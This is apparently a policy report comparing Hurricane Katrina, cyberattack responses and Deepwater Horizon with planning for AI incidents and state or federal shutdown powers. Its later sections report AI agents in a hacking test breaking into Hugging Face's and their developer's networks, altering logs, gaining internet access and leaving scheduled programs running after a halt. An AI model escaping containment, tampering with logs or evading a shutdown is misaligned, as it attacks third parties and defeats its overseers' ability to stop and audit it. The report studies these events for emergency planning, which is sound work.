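The plan had an annex for catastrophes, under which federal agencies would send help without waiting for states to ask. Chertoff never activated it. DHS later argued that it was for disasters with little or no warning, but the Senate committee found no such limit in the annex's text.

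A companion document would have listed, hour by hour, what each agency should send. It was 99% complete by late 2004, but the Defense Department then withheld its approval over a related agreement about who would pay for some medical care. The agencies signed that agreement around 6 September 2005, eight days after landfall.

The two congressional committees disagreed about what the plan required. The House committee criticised Chertoff for not declaring an "incident of national significance" by the Saturday before landfall. The Senate committee found that no declaration was necessary, because the president's emergency declaration that day had the same effect automatically. The committees had months to study the plan and still read it differently, so it isn't surprising that officials misread it in a few hours.

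Planners had foreseen most of the disaster in a 2004 exercise. In its fictional storm, "Hurricane Pam", up to 20 feet of water covered three-quarters of New Orleans and 60,000 people died. The draft plans that followed were still incomplete when Katrina arrived, although some officials used them with some success. About 100,000 residents could not leave on their own. The city's plan was to help them before a storm, but it included no arrangements for doing so. The state transport department had agreed to find vehicles but had done nothing to prepare.

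Training also came late. Louisiana's emergency agency had between 40 and 50 staff, and it filled the remaining places in its operations centre with National Guard troops who weren't trained emergency managers. Within two days of landfall, the state had a consultant there teaching the basics of the Incident Command System (ICS). Scott Wells, Lokey's deputy, thought the lessons added to the confusion.

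Mississippi did better. Carwile and the state's emergency director, Robert Latham, had a working command after two or three days of chaos. They credited earlier ICS training for state and local responders, and their own close relationship, which began before the storm. This is encouraging for joint training of AI engineers and emergency managers. But Mississippi didn't have a city that stayed flooded for weeks, so training explains only part of the difference.

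### Rescuers and neighbouring states

The Coast Guard rescued or evacuated 33,544 people. At a U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Susan Collins credited careful preparation, such as having specialist teams ready to deploy. Coast Guard crews also adapted quickly. One pilot told her that he had trained for rescues on the open sea but had to lift people off roofs among live power lines.

Rescue was the Coast Guard's normal work, and a helicopter crew can take someone off a roof without waiting for another agency. The crews did worse when they needed other organisations. Rescuers from several agencies left people on motorway overpasses in 98 °F heat, some for days without food or water, because nobody had planned where to take them. Wells complained that senior Coast Guard officers refused to meet with FEMA and the state to run searches jointly, but Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's air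 operations, thought dividing the work between two commands had been effective.

An AI developer's engineers might similarly be very good at stopping an agent on their own servers, but still leave a hospital with no idea whether its computers were safe to use.

The other clear success was the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, through which states sent nearly 68,000 people, most of them National Guard troops, to Louisiana and Mississippi. The states had already agreed who would pay, who would be liable, and whether a nurse licensed in one state could work in another.

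Personal trust helped too. Craig Fugate, who then ran Florida's emergency agency and later ran FEMA, sent search teams, water and ice to Mississippi before the paperwork existed. Carwile, who had worked with him through Florida's 2004 hurricanes, promised to sort out the forms later.

### Disagreements about the cause

All three reviews found bad planning and confused command, but they gave different weight to the storm and to the people in charge. The White House stressed the destroyed communications and the shortage of reliable information from the city. Its review did not assign blame and had a 20-page section on what went right, according to radio station WUTC's summary, *White House Report* (2006).

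The House committee found that the White House had information about the disaster, and it blamed officials for not acting on it. It blamed Chertoff most, for making decisions late or not at all. The Senate committee also criticised Chertoff, but it was harsher on Brown, who in its view lacked the leadership skills for the job. As a longer-term cause, it cited DHS's decision to move some preparedness grants away from FEMA, which weakened FEMA's relationships with state and local officials.

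The Senate committee has the stronger argument about the levee reports. The destruction in New Orleans explains why some reports were vague, but not why the operations centre overlooked reports it had received. The centre may also have received reports the committee never saw, because DHS didn't give the committee the individual desks' records.

The president's staff's share of the blame is harder to judge. The White House withheld documents from the House committee, and the two leaders of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee disagreed about the White House's role.

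### FEMA since the reform act

Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which President Bush signed in October 2006. The act kept FEMA inside DHS but made its administrator the president's main adviser on emergency management. It requires the administrator to have knowledge of the field and at least five years of executive experience. It also lets FEMA send urgent help before a state asks for it, and bars a principal federal official from directing the coordinating officer. The 2005 plan already included that last rule, but Allen had directed operations anyway.

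The response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 is some evidence that FEMA improved. President Obama declared emergencies before the storm arrived, and FEMA already had staff and supplies in place. But the law alone can't explain this early action. In 1992, FEMA sent supplies to the Hawaiian island of Kauai before local officials asked for them, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana two days before Katrina made landfall there.

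Staffing has remained a weakness. After three large hurricanes in 2017, congressional auditors found that more than half of FEMA's deployed staff were in jobs it hadn't rated them qualified to do. FEMA then lost almost a tenth of its workforce in the first half of 2025 and began the hurricane season with only about 12% of its incident management staff available. For about six months of 2025, its acting head was David Richardson, who had no background in emergency management, so the act's experience requirement did not guarantee an experienced leader. By 2026, states were also waiting longer for decisions on disaster aid. A governor who needed federal help to look after the public in an AI incident would be relying on a stretched agency.

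### What carries over to AI incidents

Much of what happened during Katrina has no close equivalent in AI incidents. Few AI incidents would require moving a whole city's population, although hospitals might have to move patients. Phones would usually work, unless the phone network itself was attacked. Katrina also came with days of warning. The House committee found that 56 hours before landfall, forecasters already saw an extremely high probability of catastrophic flooding in New Orleans. An AI developer, by contrast, might notice odd behaviour in a model for weeks without being able to say where or when it would do harm.

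Of the failures during Katrina, the handling of the levee reports applies most directly to AI incidents, because broken phones don't explain it. The reports reached Washington, but people there waited for confirmation. Early reports of AI incidents will also be unconfirmed, and often only the developer will be able to confirm them. An agency could decide in advance which steps to take without confirmation. Calling hospitals to ask whether anything is wrong does little harm if the report is false, but shutting down a system that those hospitals use could hurt people.

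During Katrina, officials discounted reports of flooding because they expected a hurricane to cause floods. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test and let the test continue. People expect strange behaviour in a hacking test, so it is harder to notice when that behaviour becomes dangerous. A duty officer would do better to ask whether the agent could still reach outside computers, just as officials in 2005 needed to ask whether water was still coming in.

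The confusion over command could easily recur in an AI incident. A state agency, the FBI, federal cybersecurity staff and the developer might start separate responses, and appointing another coordinator wouldn't help unless that person had some authority. During the Katrina response, Allen had to take a second post before he could spend federal money.

Unpractised plans are also a problem today, since Cal OES was still writing its procedures for serious AI reports in August 2026. The Hurricane Pam exercise suggests that exercises achieve little unless somebody has a deadline for fixing the problems they uncover. Because AI incidents may come without warning, the interstate compact is a better model than a stockpile of supplies. States could agree now on who pays for borrowed AI specialists, who is liable for their mistakes and what confidential material they may see, before anyone knows which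 state will need them.

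## What reviews of cyber incident responses found

Cyberattacks are the closest precedent for AI incidents. Since 2018, several states have brought emergency managers into the response to malicious software, a hazard most of these managers knew little about. The records of five attacks give some idea of what the managers added, what they left to specialists, and how often anyone called them in.

### How the federal government divides the work

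President Obama set out the federal arrangement in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (July 2016), usually called PPD-41. It defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that harms or imminently threatens computers, data or the physical equipment that computers control. The definition doesn't require a human attacker, so an AI agent that escaped onto another company's servers would qualify before it had hurt anyone, whereas most categories in the state AI laws require actual harm.

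Federal agencies do three kinds of work at the same time. In a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to harm national security, the economy, public safety or certain other interests, each has a lead agency:

- **Threat response** means investigating the attack, finding out who is behind it, identifying other victims and disrupting the attacker. The FBI leads.
- **Asset response** means helping victims protect their systems, and warning others with the same weakness. DHS leads, now through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.
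- **Intelligence support** means analysing the wider threat and working out what nobody knows yet. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads.

The victim has to keep its own services running, and the federal government usually takes no part in that if the victim is a private company. A private hospital under attack could get investigators and technical help through this arrangement, but it would have to turn to emergency managers for help moving its patients.

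The agencies coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Two agencies can request one, the National Security Council's committees can order one, and one can form automatically when an incident affects infrastructure on DHS's list of the most critical. The group can also include states and private companies. Like the unified command used in disasters, it doesn't change any agency's legal powers. But each agency also keeps control of its own staff, so the group has no equivalent of the single operations chief who directs field work in a disaster. If an attack has physical effects, the cyber group is supposed to combine with the group managing those effects.

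An AI incident fits this scheme fairly well, except that PPD-41 provides for attackers and victims but not for a company whose own product carries out the attack. Federal responders generally leave it to the affected organisation to warn other companies and the public. This is considerate towards a victim, but it could be a mistake if the company is a developer with reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI was both victim and developer in July 2026, when its agents attacked its own network as well as Hugging Face's.

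The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in December 2016, explains how agencies, states and companies should carry out the directive. It predates CISA, which Congress created in 2018. CISA released a draft replacement for comment in December 2024 but had not finished it when the Trump administration took office the next month.

### The federal 72-hour rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Under the Act, companies that run critical infrastructure will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The requirements don't take effect until CISA finalizes its rule, and CISA missed the legal deadline for doing so.

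CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). It was still there on 10 November, when Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that CISA had meanwhile added questions about attackers' methods to its existing form. Many companies already report to other regulators, which is part of the difficulty. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new duty around the old ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

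Once in force, the rule will require reports from victims, while the state AI laws require them from developers. If an AI agent locked the staff of a large hospital out of their records and patients died, the hospital might have to report to CISA within 72 hours, and the developer would have up to 15 days to report the same event to Cal OES. Neither report would have to mention the other, so someone would have to see both to realise that they describe one incident. The state laws don't require anyone to compare them.

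### Five attacks and who handled them

Four of the five attacks involved ransomware, which is software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. The fifth, SolarWinds, was espionage.

| Attack | Who noticed | Who judged it | Who coordinated | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's transport department, 2018 | Staff who saw ransom messages; backup software that detected the malware | The state's IT office and its contractors | The IT office alone at first, then a unified command with emergency managers | About four weeks |
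| Texas local governments, 2019 | The towns and other local bodies that lost their computers | The state's IT department | The IT department, with the state emergency operations centre | One week until every site was ready to rebuild; longer for some to return to normal |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A private cybersecurity firm | The firm, then federal technical agencies | A federal coordination group | Four months until the group disbanded; longer for some agencies |
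| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A control-room employee | The company and its contractors | The company for the pipeline; the Department of Energy for the federal response | Five days until fuel flowed again |
| Nevada's state government, 2025 | The state's technology office | The same office and its contractors | The same office, with the governor's office | About 28 days |

Emergency managers didn't notice or diagnose any of the five incidents. They had a substantial part in coordinating the response in Colorado and Texas, and a smaller part or none in the others.

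The Texas attack hit more than 20 local governments on 16 August 2019, most of them small. Many relied on the same outside company to manage their computers, and the attackers got in through that company. A clerk in one town could not have known this, but the state's Department of Information Resources was hearing from one town after another that morning and could see that it was a single attack. The department led the technical work, and the Texas Division of Emergency Management brought in other state agencies through its operations centre. This division of work was sensible because the problem was technical, but teams also had to reach more than 20 places across a very large state. An AI company whose agents work for many small customers could create the same situation.

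A Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that it had shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour and a quarter because staff didn't know whether the malware could reach the pipeline's controls. Colonial called the FBI, which then told CISA. PPD-41 requires the first federal agency that hears of an incident to tell the others quickly. California's law allows but does not require Cal OES to forward an AI report.

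The Colonial pipeline normally carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and panic buying emptied many petrol stations after it shut down. Federal officials relaxed the limits on lorry drivers' hours and some fuel standards, and several governors declared emergencies. The officials didn't need to understand ransomware to do this, but they did need to know when the pipeline would restart, and only Colonial could tell them.

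### What emergency managers did in Colorado

Colorado's response to a 2018 ransomware attack is the best documented example of emergency managers joining a cyber response. In February 2018, the state's transport department set up a temporary server to test a new process. The server was open to the internet, connected to the department's internal network, and lacked the state's usual security. Attackers got in within two days. On 21 February, staff found ransom messages when they turned on their computers, according to The Colorado Sun. The ransomware infected 1,274 laptops, 427 desktops and 339 servers, as well as the department's internet phones at 200 sites.

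In Colorado, the governor's IT office led the response to the cyberattack for the first eight days. StateScoop's *What Colorado learned from treating a cyberattack like a disaster* reports that some of its staff worked 20-hour shifts and that Deborah Blyth, the state's chief information security officer, fetched the pizza herself. Then the malware started spreading again. On 1 March, Governor John Hickenlooper declared an emergency, the first by any state over a cyberattack. The declaration brought in the state's emergency managers and let Colorado borrow staff from other states.

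On 3 March, the transport department, the IT office and the emergency managers formed a unified command. Cyberkraft's *Colorado DOT Lessons Learned from 2018 Ransomware Attacks* (2022), which reproduces a summary of the response, reports that they finished containing the malware on 8 March and removing it on 9 March. Restoring the department's services took most of the rest of the month, and Colorado did not pay the ransom.

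The emergency managers began by getting everyone to agree on what to restore first. The transport department wanted its financial system restored, since it handled about $100 million of payments a month, while the IT office wanted to secure the state's network. They agreed to put the financial system first so that the department could make its next payday. They would also keep the traffic systems separate from the infected ones, and then return the department to normal business. *Lessons in Resiliency*, a set of slides by Willis, the director of Colorado's Office of Emergency Management, recommends posting such priorities on the wall and lists "referee" among the office's jobs.

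The emergency managers then took over logistics. They scheduled shifts so that everyone slept, kept a record of who was working on the response, and arranged food other than pizza. They delivered pallets of bottled water because some of the specialists had become badly dehydrated, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Colorado’s Ransomware Resolution Shows How to Avoid Cyber Catastrophe*. They also used the interstate compact to bring in IT workers from other states to relieve the tired ones. These workers wiped and reloaded many of the infected machines, so the compact can supply computer staff too.

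They also improved the flow of information by moving the transport department's meetings so that its managers would hear the response teams' latest findings, and by helping coordinate what the state told the public.

Specialists continued to do the technical work. Willis describes three teams, which dealt with the malware, the network, and laptops and desktops. In his chart of the planned organisation, all three came under Blyth and her cyber response team. The teams drew on the IT office and its contractors, and the National Guard and DHS supplied extra experts. Blyth said in TechTarget's *Colorado CISO details SamSam ransomware attack, recovery* that the FBI was on site "the entire time", collecting evidence.

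A second chart in Willis's slides shows the organisation that actually formed, which was messier than the planned one. It adds FEMA, the contractors' head offices, the media and two separate spokespeople. Given another chance, Willis would set up the unified command and settle the contractors' roles sooner, and "stop chasing the bad guy sooner". The last change involves the same choice between investigation and repair as the invented hospital case.

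Colorado also shows how an ordinary emergency plan can make a technical incident worse. Under the transport department's plan for losing its offices, employees were to take their laptops to the health department's headquarters and work from there. Two employees set off with their laptops, but someone stopped them on the way. An infected laptop could have spread the ransomware to the health department's network. One transport official said the plan would have suited a meteor strike better than a cyberattack. Similarly, a hospital might move its work to a backup site during an AI incident and find that the same AI agent has access there.

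### Whether they made the recovery faster

In Colorado, responders contained the malware within five days of forming a unified command, after eight days of technical work had ended with it spreading again. The emergency managers may have helped, but the emergency declaration brought in more technical staff at about the same time, and by March the specialists had already spent a week learning how the malware behaved. Nobody has estimated how many days the emergency managers saved.

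Colorado's own after-action report, summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups, and coordination* (2019), gave much of the credit to technical preparation. The state had divided its network into separate parts, which kept the malware inside one department, and it had finished a system of offline backups the year before. The report also credited the unified command with giving clear direction to the many agencies and contractors involved. However, it found that the IT office had not rehearsed its cyber response plan often enough, so there was no systematic way to escalate. Responders had to redraw the network diagrams from memory because the ransomware had encrypted the originals.

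Most of the praise for the emergency managers comes from emergency managers. Willis ran the office concerned, and Kevin Klein, who described the food and the shifts to StateScoop and an audience of state officials, was the state's director of homeland security and emergency management. Blyth's account is more convincing because she led the technical side and so had the least reason to exaggerate what the emergency managers added. She too found that some of their methods worked for a cyberattack.

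The most likely way better shifts could have sped up the technical work is by reducing mistakes. The attackers had hidden ways back into the network in a couple of outdated systems, and someone in the twentieth hour of a shift is more likely to overlook one than someone who has slept. This is plausible, but the reviews didn't test it.

Nevada is a useful comparison because its emergency managers seem to have done much less. On 24 August 2025, the state's technology office found that many of its systems had failed, and it soon confirmed a ransomware attack. The attack disrupted more than 60 state agencies, and the state temporarily closed its offices. In a briefing for the state's homeland security commission, the Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026) says it ran the response itself with the governor's office and the heads of other agencies. The briefing mentions emergency management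 once, as "communications partners". Nevada finished restoring services in about 28 days. In Colorado, where the attack hit a single department, responders had recovered about 80% of the systems after a month.

Nevada's recovery time suggests that emergency managers are not essential to a quick recovery, but the comparison is loose. Nevada had cyber insurance and had negotiated contracts with specialist firms in advance, so outside experts started within hours. It could also learn from seven years of other states' experience. The technology office wrote the briefing and may have understated what others did.

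Nevada also adopted some of the habits that Colorado got from its emergency managers. It set up one public website for news of the recovery and gave updates on a schedule. Before releasing any information, officials asked four questions:

1. Does it help the public take the right action?
2. Could it help the attacker?
3. Have the police or other partners asked the state to hold it back?
4. Are the protective measures already in place?

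These practices would work for an AI incident almost unchanged. Nevada's experience suggests that they may matter more than which agency supplies them. A technical agency that handled AI incidents could hire a logistics chief and a good spokesperson, but getting the power to borrow 50 people from other states would be harder.

Emergency managers were also most useful in a long response. In Colorado they arrived on the ninth day, whereas the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was over in about three days. A month of well-run shifts could make a real difference to hospitals rebuilding their records after an AI attack, but it would do little for an engineer trying to stop an agent the same night.

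Other states have copied Colorado. The National Governors Association (2019) described governors developing and testing plans for cyberattacks that threaten public safety or need several agencies to respond. Many states have also added simulated cyberattacks to their disaster drills. Willis recommends that such exercises include emergency managers and the people who run the affected services as well as IT staff, because Colorado's earlier exercises had left some of them out.

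### An intrusion that caused no visible emergency

The four ransomware cases are a poor guide to AI incidents that cause no outage. Ransomware is unusually easy to notice because the attacker wants the victim to know about it. Nobody in these cases had to decide whether a short, vague report was real, because the screens were locked and the attackers had left a note demanding money. Each case also had a known victim with a strong interest in ending the incident. Governments are more likely to talk about a response that went well, and Klein told Colorado's story at a summit for governors' officials.

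SolarWinds sold software that many organisations used to monitor their computer networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Russian intelligence officers got into the company's network as early as January 2019. In February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that later went out in software updates. To avoid detection, the code stayed inactive for about two weeks after a customer installed the update. It then sent information about the customer's systems back to the Russians, who decided which customers to spy on.

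Nearly 18,000 customers may have received the code, and the Russians then broke into fewer than 100 of them, including nine federal agencies. A private cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020, almost two years after the original break-in.

Nothing had stopped working and there was nobody to shelter or evacuate, so no state emergency desk would have had a reason to take a call. But the incident was still dangerous, because the Russians had enough access to carry out much more destructive attacks.

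Federal agencies responded quickly once the firm disclosed the breach in December. On 13 December, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected software. Three days later, CISA, the FBI and ODNI announced a coordination group, with support from the National Security Agency. The group met every day at first and disbanded in April 2021. In August 2021, four of the affected agencies were still removing the Russian hackers from their networks or had only recently finished.

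Three of the four agencies told GAO that the group had improved coordination because it gave them one place to share information. The main problems were with the evidence. Some agencies kept logs of network activity for only 90 or 180 days, and others kept none, so the records of an intrusion that began months earlier might no longer exist. Of the 12 agencies that reported their own lessons to GAO, eight had gaps in their records that slowed the response. An AI developer with incomplete logs would have the same problem, and its agents might also have altered the logs it kept, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

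Secrecy also slowed responses, because law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies had information at different levels of classification, and officials found sharing it difficult and time-consuming. If federal agencies had this much trouble sharing information with each other, a state duty officer asking about a stolen AI model would probably wait longer.

Private companies helped more in the next large incident. In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and the government formed a second coordination group. About ten companies joined as formal partners and helped the government see how far the problem had spread. When both groups disbanded, the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) listed the inclusion of companies first among the lessons for future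 incidents. For an AI incident, this supports giving the developer a place in the response from the start, as long as someone else checks what it reports.

The theft of an AI model's weights, or an agent quietly copying itself onto rented servers, would be much more like SolarWinds than like the Colorado incident. An agent that locked nurses out of their records would be more like ransomware. The cyber reviews therefore give emergency managers the most credit in the kind of incident that would reach them even without an AI law.

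### The board that reviewed major attacks

After SolarWinds, President Biden ordered DHS to create a Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together federal officials and private experts to study large cyberattacks and publish what they learned. The order made SolarWinds the subject of the board's first review. But the board didn't start work until 2022, when it studied a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and it never reviewed SolarWinds.

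Officials at the National Security Council conducted their own review of SolarWinds but restricted who could read it. GAO could describe only the review's general themes, such as better sharing between government and industry. Officials told GAO that nobody would formally review the response to the Exchange attack.

The board published three reports. The second, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into several large companies. The third and best known, in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The State Department noticed the hackers before Microsoft did, partly because it had paid for detailed logs that many other customers lacked.

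In January 2025, just after President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies, and did not finish. Democratic senators later asked the department to restore the board, but by mid-2025 the department had appointed no new members and no other body had the same job.

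Without such a board, the public has to rely on reviews by the people who ran the response, as in Colorado and Nevada, or by auditors such as GAO, whose SolarWinds report came out 13 months after the attack became public. Self-review would be a bigger problem after an AI incident that the developer had caused. Reviving the board would only partly solve this, because it had no power to demand documents and a developer could refuse to hand over its logs.

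## Who can stop an AI system in an emergency

A report about a runaway AI agent speeds the response only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government had legal authority to direct the response but no equipment to stop the leak.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well, almost a mile under water, for 87 days. The Coast Guard led the response and had practised skimming oil and protecting beaches, but it couldn't close the well. BP and its contractors had the ships, the underwater robots and nearly all the people who knew how to use them. Admiral Thad Allen, who was in charge of the response, said in May that pushing BP aside would raise the question of what to replace it with.

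President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and it published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011. *Stopping the Spill*, a paper by the commission's staff, describes the work on the well. In the first weeks, the federal officials working with BP mostly checked that its plans were safe to carry out. They did much less to judge whether a plan would work or whether there was a better one.

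BP also controlled most of the data. The first official estimate of the leak was 1,000 barrels a day. On 28 April, officials raised it to 5,000, based on a government scientist's quick one-page calculation, and kept it there for a month. On 12 May, BP released 30 seconds of underwater video, which Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, used to estimate a leak of about 70,000 barrels a day. The government's final figure, 62,000 at the start and 53,000 by the time the well closed, was far closer to Wereley's estimate than to the official 5,000.

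Officials said the low estimate hadn't affected the clean-up, because they were preparing for something worse anyway. But the commission thought the estimate had hampered attempts to close the well, especially the "top kill" in late May, when BP pumped heavy mud into the well but failed to stop the oil.

Oversight improved after Obama sent his energy secretary, the physicist Steven Chu, to Houston with scientists from the national laboratories. Few of them had worked on oil wells, but they pressed BP for data and looked for ways each plan could go wrong. Their most important test came on 15 July, when BP closed a new cap on the well. The pressure reading was about 6,600 pounds per square inch, which was inconclusive. A reading above 7,500 would have meant that the well was sound, while one below 6,000 would have meant that oil was probably escaping into the surrounding rock and might break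 through the seabed, where nobody could cap it.

Some of the government's advisers wanted to reopen the well. Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, worked through the night from a phone photograph of the pressure readings. He showed that a sound well could give the same readings if the reservoir had already lost a lot of oil, and the well stayed closed.

This is good evidence that outside specialists can check a company's work during an emergency, provided they get the data and someone with authority listens to them. But Cal OES has no power to demand data from an AI developer. Halting an AI model is also harder in one respect than closing an oil well, because a hospital may depend on the model, while nobody depended on the leak.

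### Switches that developers control

Stopping a model that runs on its developer's own computers can be very quick. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took about 17,600 actions in roughly three days. At that average pace, they would have taken two or three more actions in the 35 seconds after a halt order.

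So a switch like this would be fast enough to stop a similar attack if someone decided to use it. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue.

Stopping a model's output doesn't stop programs its agents have already scheduled, as in the invented hospital case. A developer can usually cut off customers' access, but it can't disable a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers.

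Developers sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A government would need its own power to stop a system mainly when the developer disagrees that there is an emergency or is still investigating.

### Powers that governments already have

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take down its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the federal arrangements as a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on testing new models states that it creates no licensing requirement.

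The episode shows that a federal order can take a model off the market, but it is weaker evidence that such an order could stop an AI system in an emergency. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, so they fit a model sold around the world much better than one a company is testing internally. Anthropic also complied, so nobody learned what the department would have done if the company had refused.

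The European Commission has had more direct powers since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can test a general-purpose model and require the developer to reduce any serious systemic risk that the test reveals. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act allows for a "structured dialogue" with the company first, which would suit a disagreement about safeguards better than an attack in progress. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption prevents the Commission from acting when a model escapes from a test.

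An American governor would have to rely on general emergency law. During a state of emergency, California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor use all of the state's police power, its general power to protect health and safety, within the area the declaration covers. In 2021 a state appeals court held that the act lets a governor make new rules as well as suspend old ones. A governor could therefore probably order a San Francisco company to halt a model that was shutting down the city's hospitals.

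This may not work, for several reasons. The emergency has to exist first, and a theft of model weights or an escaped agent may not qualify until people are in danger. The model may be running outside the declared area, in Oregon or Ireland. Refusing a lawful order is a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in jail. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, although an executive might take the jail term seriously. The governor could instead commandeer the servers and pay for them, but would then face Allen's problem of who would run them.

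The president has limited power to stop an AI system in an emergency. The Stafford Act, the law behind federal disaster declarations, lets the president send money, supplies and staff and direct federal agencies to help, but it doesn't let the president order a private company to switch off its product. A crisis doesn't by itself create that power either. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it.

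### California's order and the November recommendations

California has been debating AI shutdowns for more than two years. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have barred developers from training a large model until they could "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

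After the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, Newsom changed his mind. He signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026. It told the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, to consult Cal OES and national experts and send him recommendations by 16 November. They had to address the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to state law:

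1. Independent inspectors would work inside large developers' labs.
2. Independent organisations would verify the safety documents that developers already have to file.
3. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an independent organisation would keep checking that it worked.
4. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover a range of losses of control, including the recently reported ones.

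The order didn't create a kill switch or give anyone the power to use one. Cal OES was to be consulted, which made sense for an agency that knows about emergencies but has little experience with AI models.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends that developers have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) explains that the "kill switch" would consist of several layers of intervention. A layered approach is sensible because the right response is often smaller than a full shutdown. A developer might block one customer, or stop agents from running commands while leaving an ordinary chatbot available.

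Developers would also have to report most critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and "imminent catastrophic risks" within 24 hours. The wider definition of a critical safety incident matters at least as much as the deadline, because a state can't order a shutdown over an escaped agent if the law lets the developer wait to report the escape until somebody gets hurt.

The plan depends heavily on verification, but a switch is easy to demonstrate under good conditions. A more useful test would start 500 harmless agents, let some of them schedule programs to run later, and give the halt order without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The inspectors would then watch the network for a day to see what was still running. California isn't ready to do this yet. The September order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to post the criteria for organisations to become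 official verifiers.

The report also recommends standby authority to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, but not an immediate cap. AI Special Session's *Newsom* calls for the cap to start at once, arguing that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. A cap would slow the arrival of more dangerous models, while a shutdown order deals with one that is already causing trouble.

None of this is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to seek laws soon on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", according to Johnson. Newsom plans an order that would let agencies start preparing for new AI rules before they pass (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). That could save months of hiring and drafting, but an executive order can't give an agency a shutdown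 power that the legislature hasn't created.

### Who would give the order

Neither the announcement by the Governor of California nor the report by Johnson names an agency that would order a shutdown. There are at least four candidates:

- **Cal OES** has staff on duty at night and could find out which hospitals and utilities use the model, but it has few people who could judge whether the model was still dangerous.
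- **The Government Operations Agency** wrote the recommendations and will oversee the verifiers, but it isn't an emergency service.
- **The Attorney General** can go to court, and judges can act within hours in urgent cases. But the Attorney General is already suing OpenAI over the July attack, so the company might suspect that an order was part of the lawsuit.
- **The governor** has the clearest public responsibility but would depend on advice from the others.

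The governor would probably be the best person to order a full shutdown, with a technical agency advising on the model and Cal OES advising on the people who rely on it. A lower-ranking official could order smaller steps, such as blocking one customer for six hours, so that the governor doesn't have to approve each one.

Since the power is meant for companies that refuse to act, a law would have to define refusal. An official needs to know whether the power applies when a developer hasn't answered the phone for 40 minutes, or has switched off one group of agents but wants to keep the rest running. The simplest rule might be to set a short deadline and treat silence after it as refusal.

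A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The secretary could ask FEMA about the people at risk and CISA about the computers, since both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security. However, the secretary during Hurricane Katrina had similar access to advice and went to bed wrongly believing that the levees had held.

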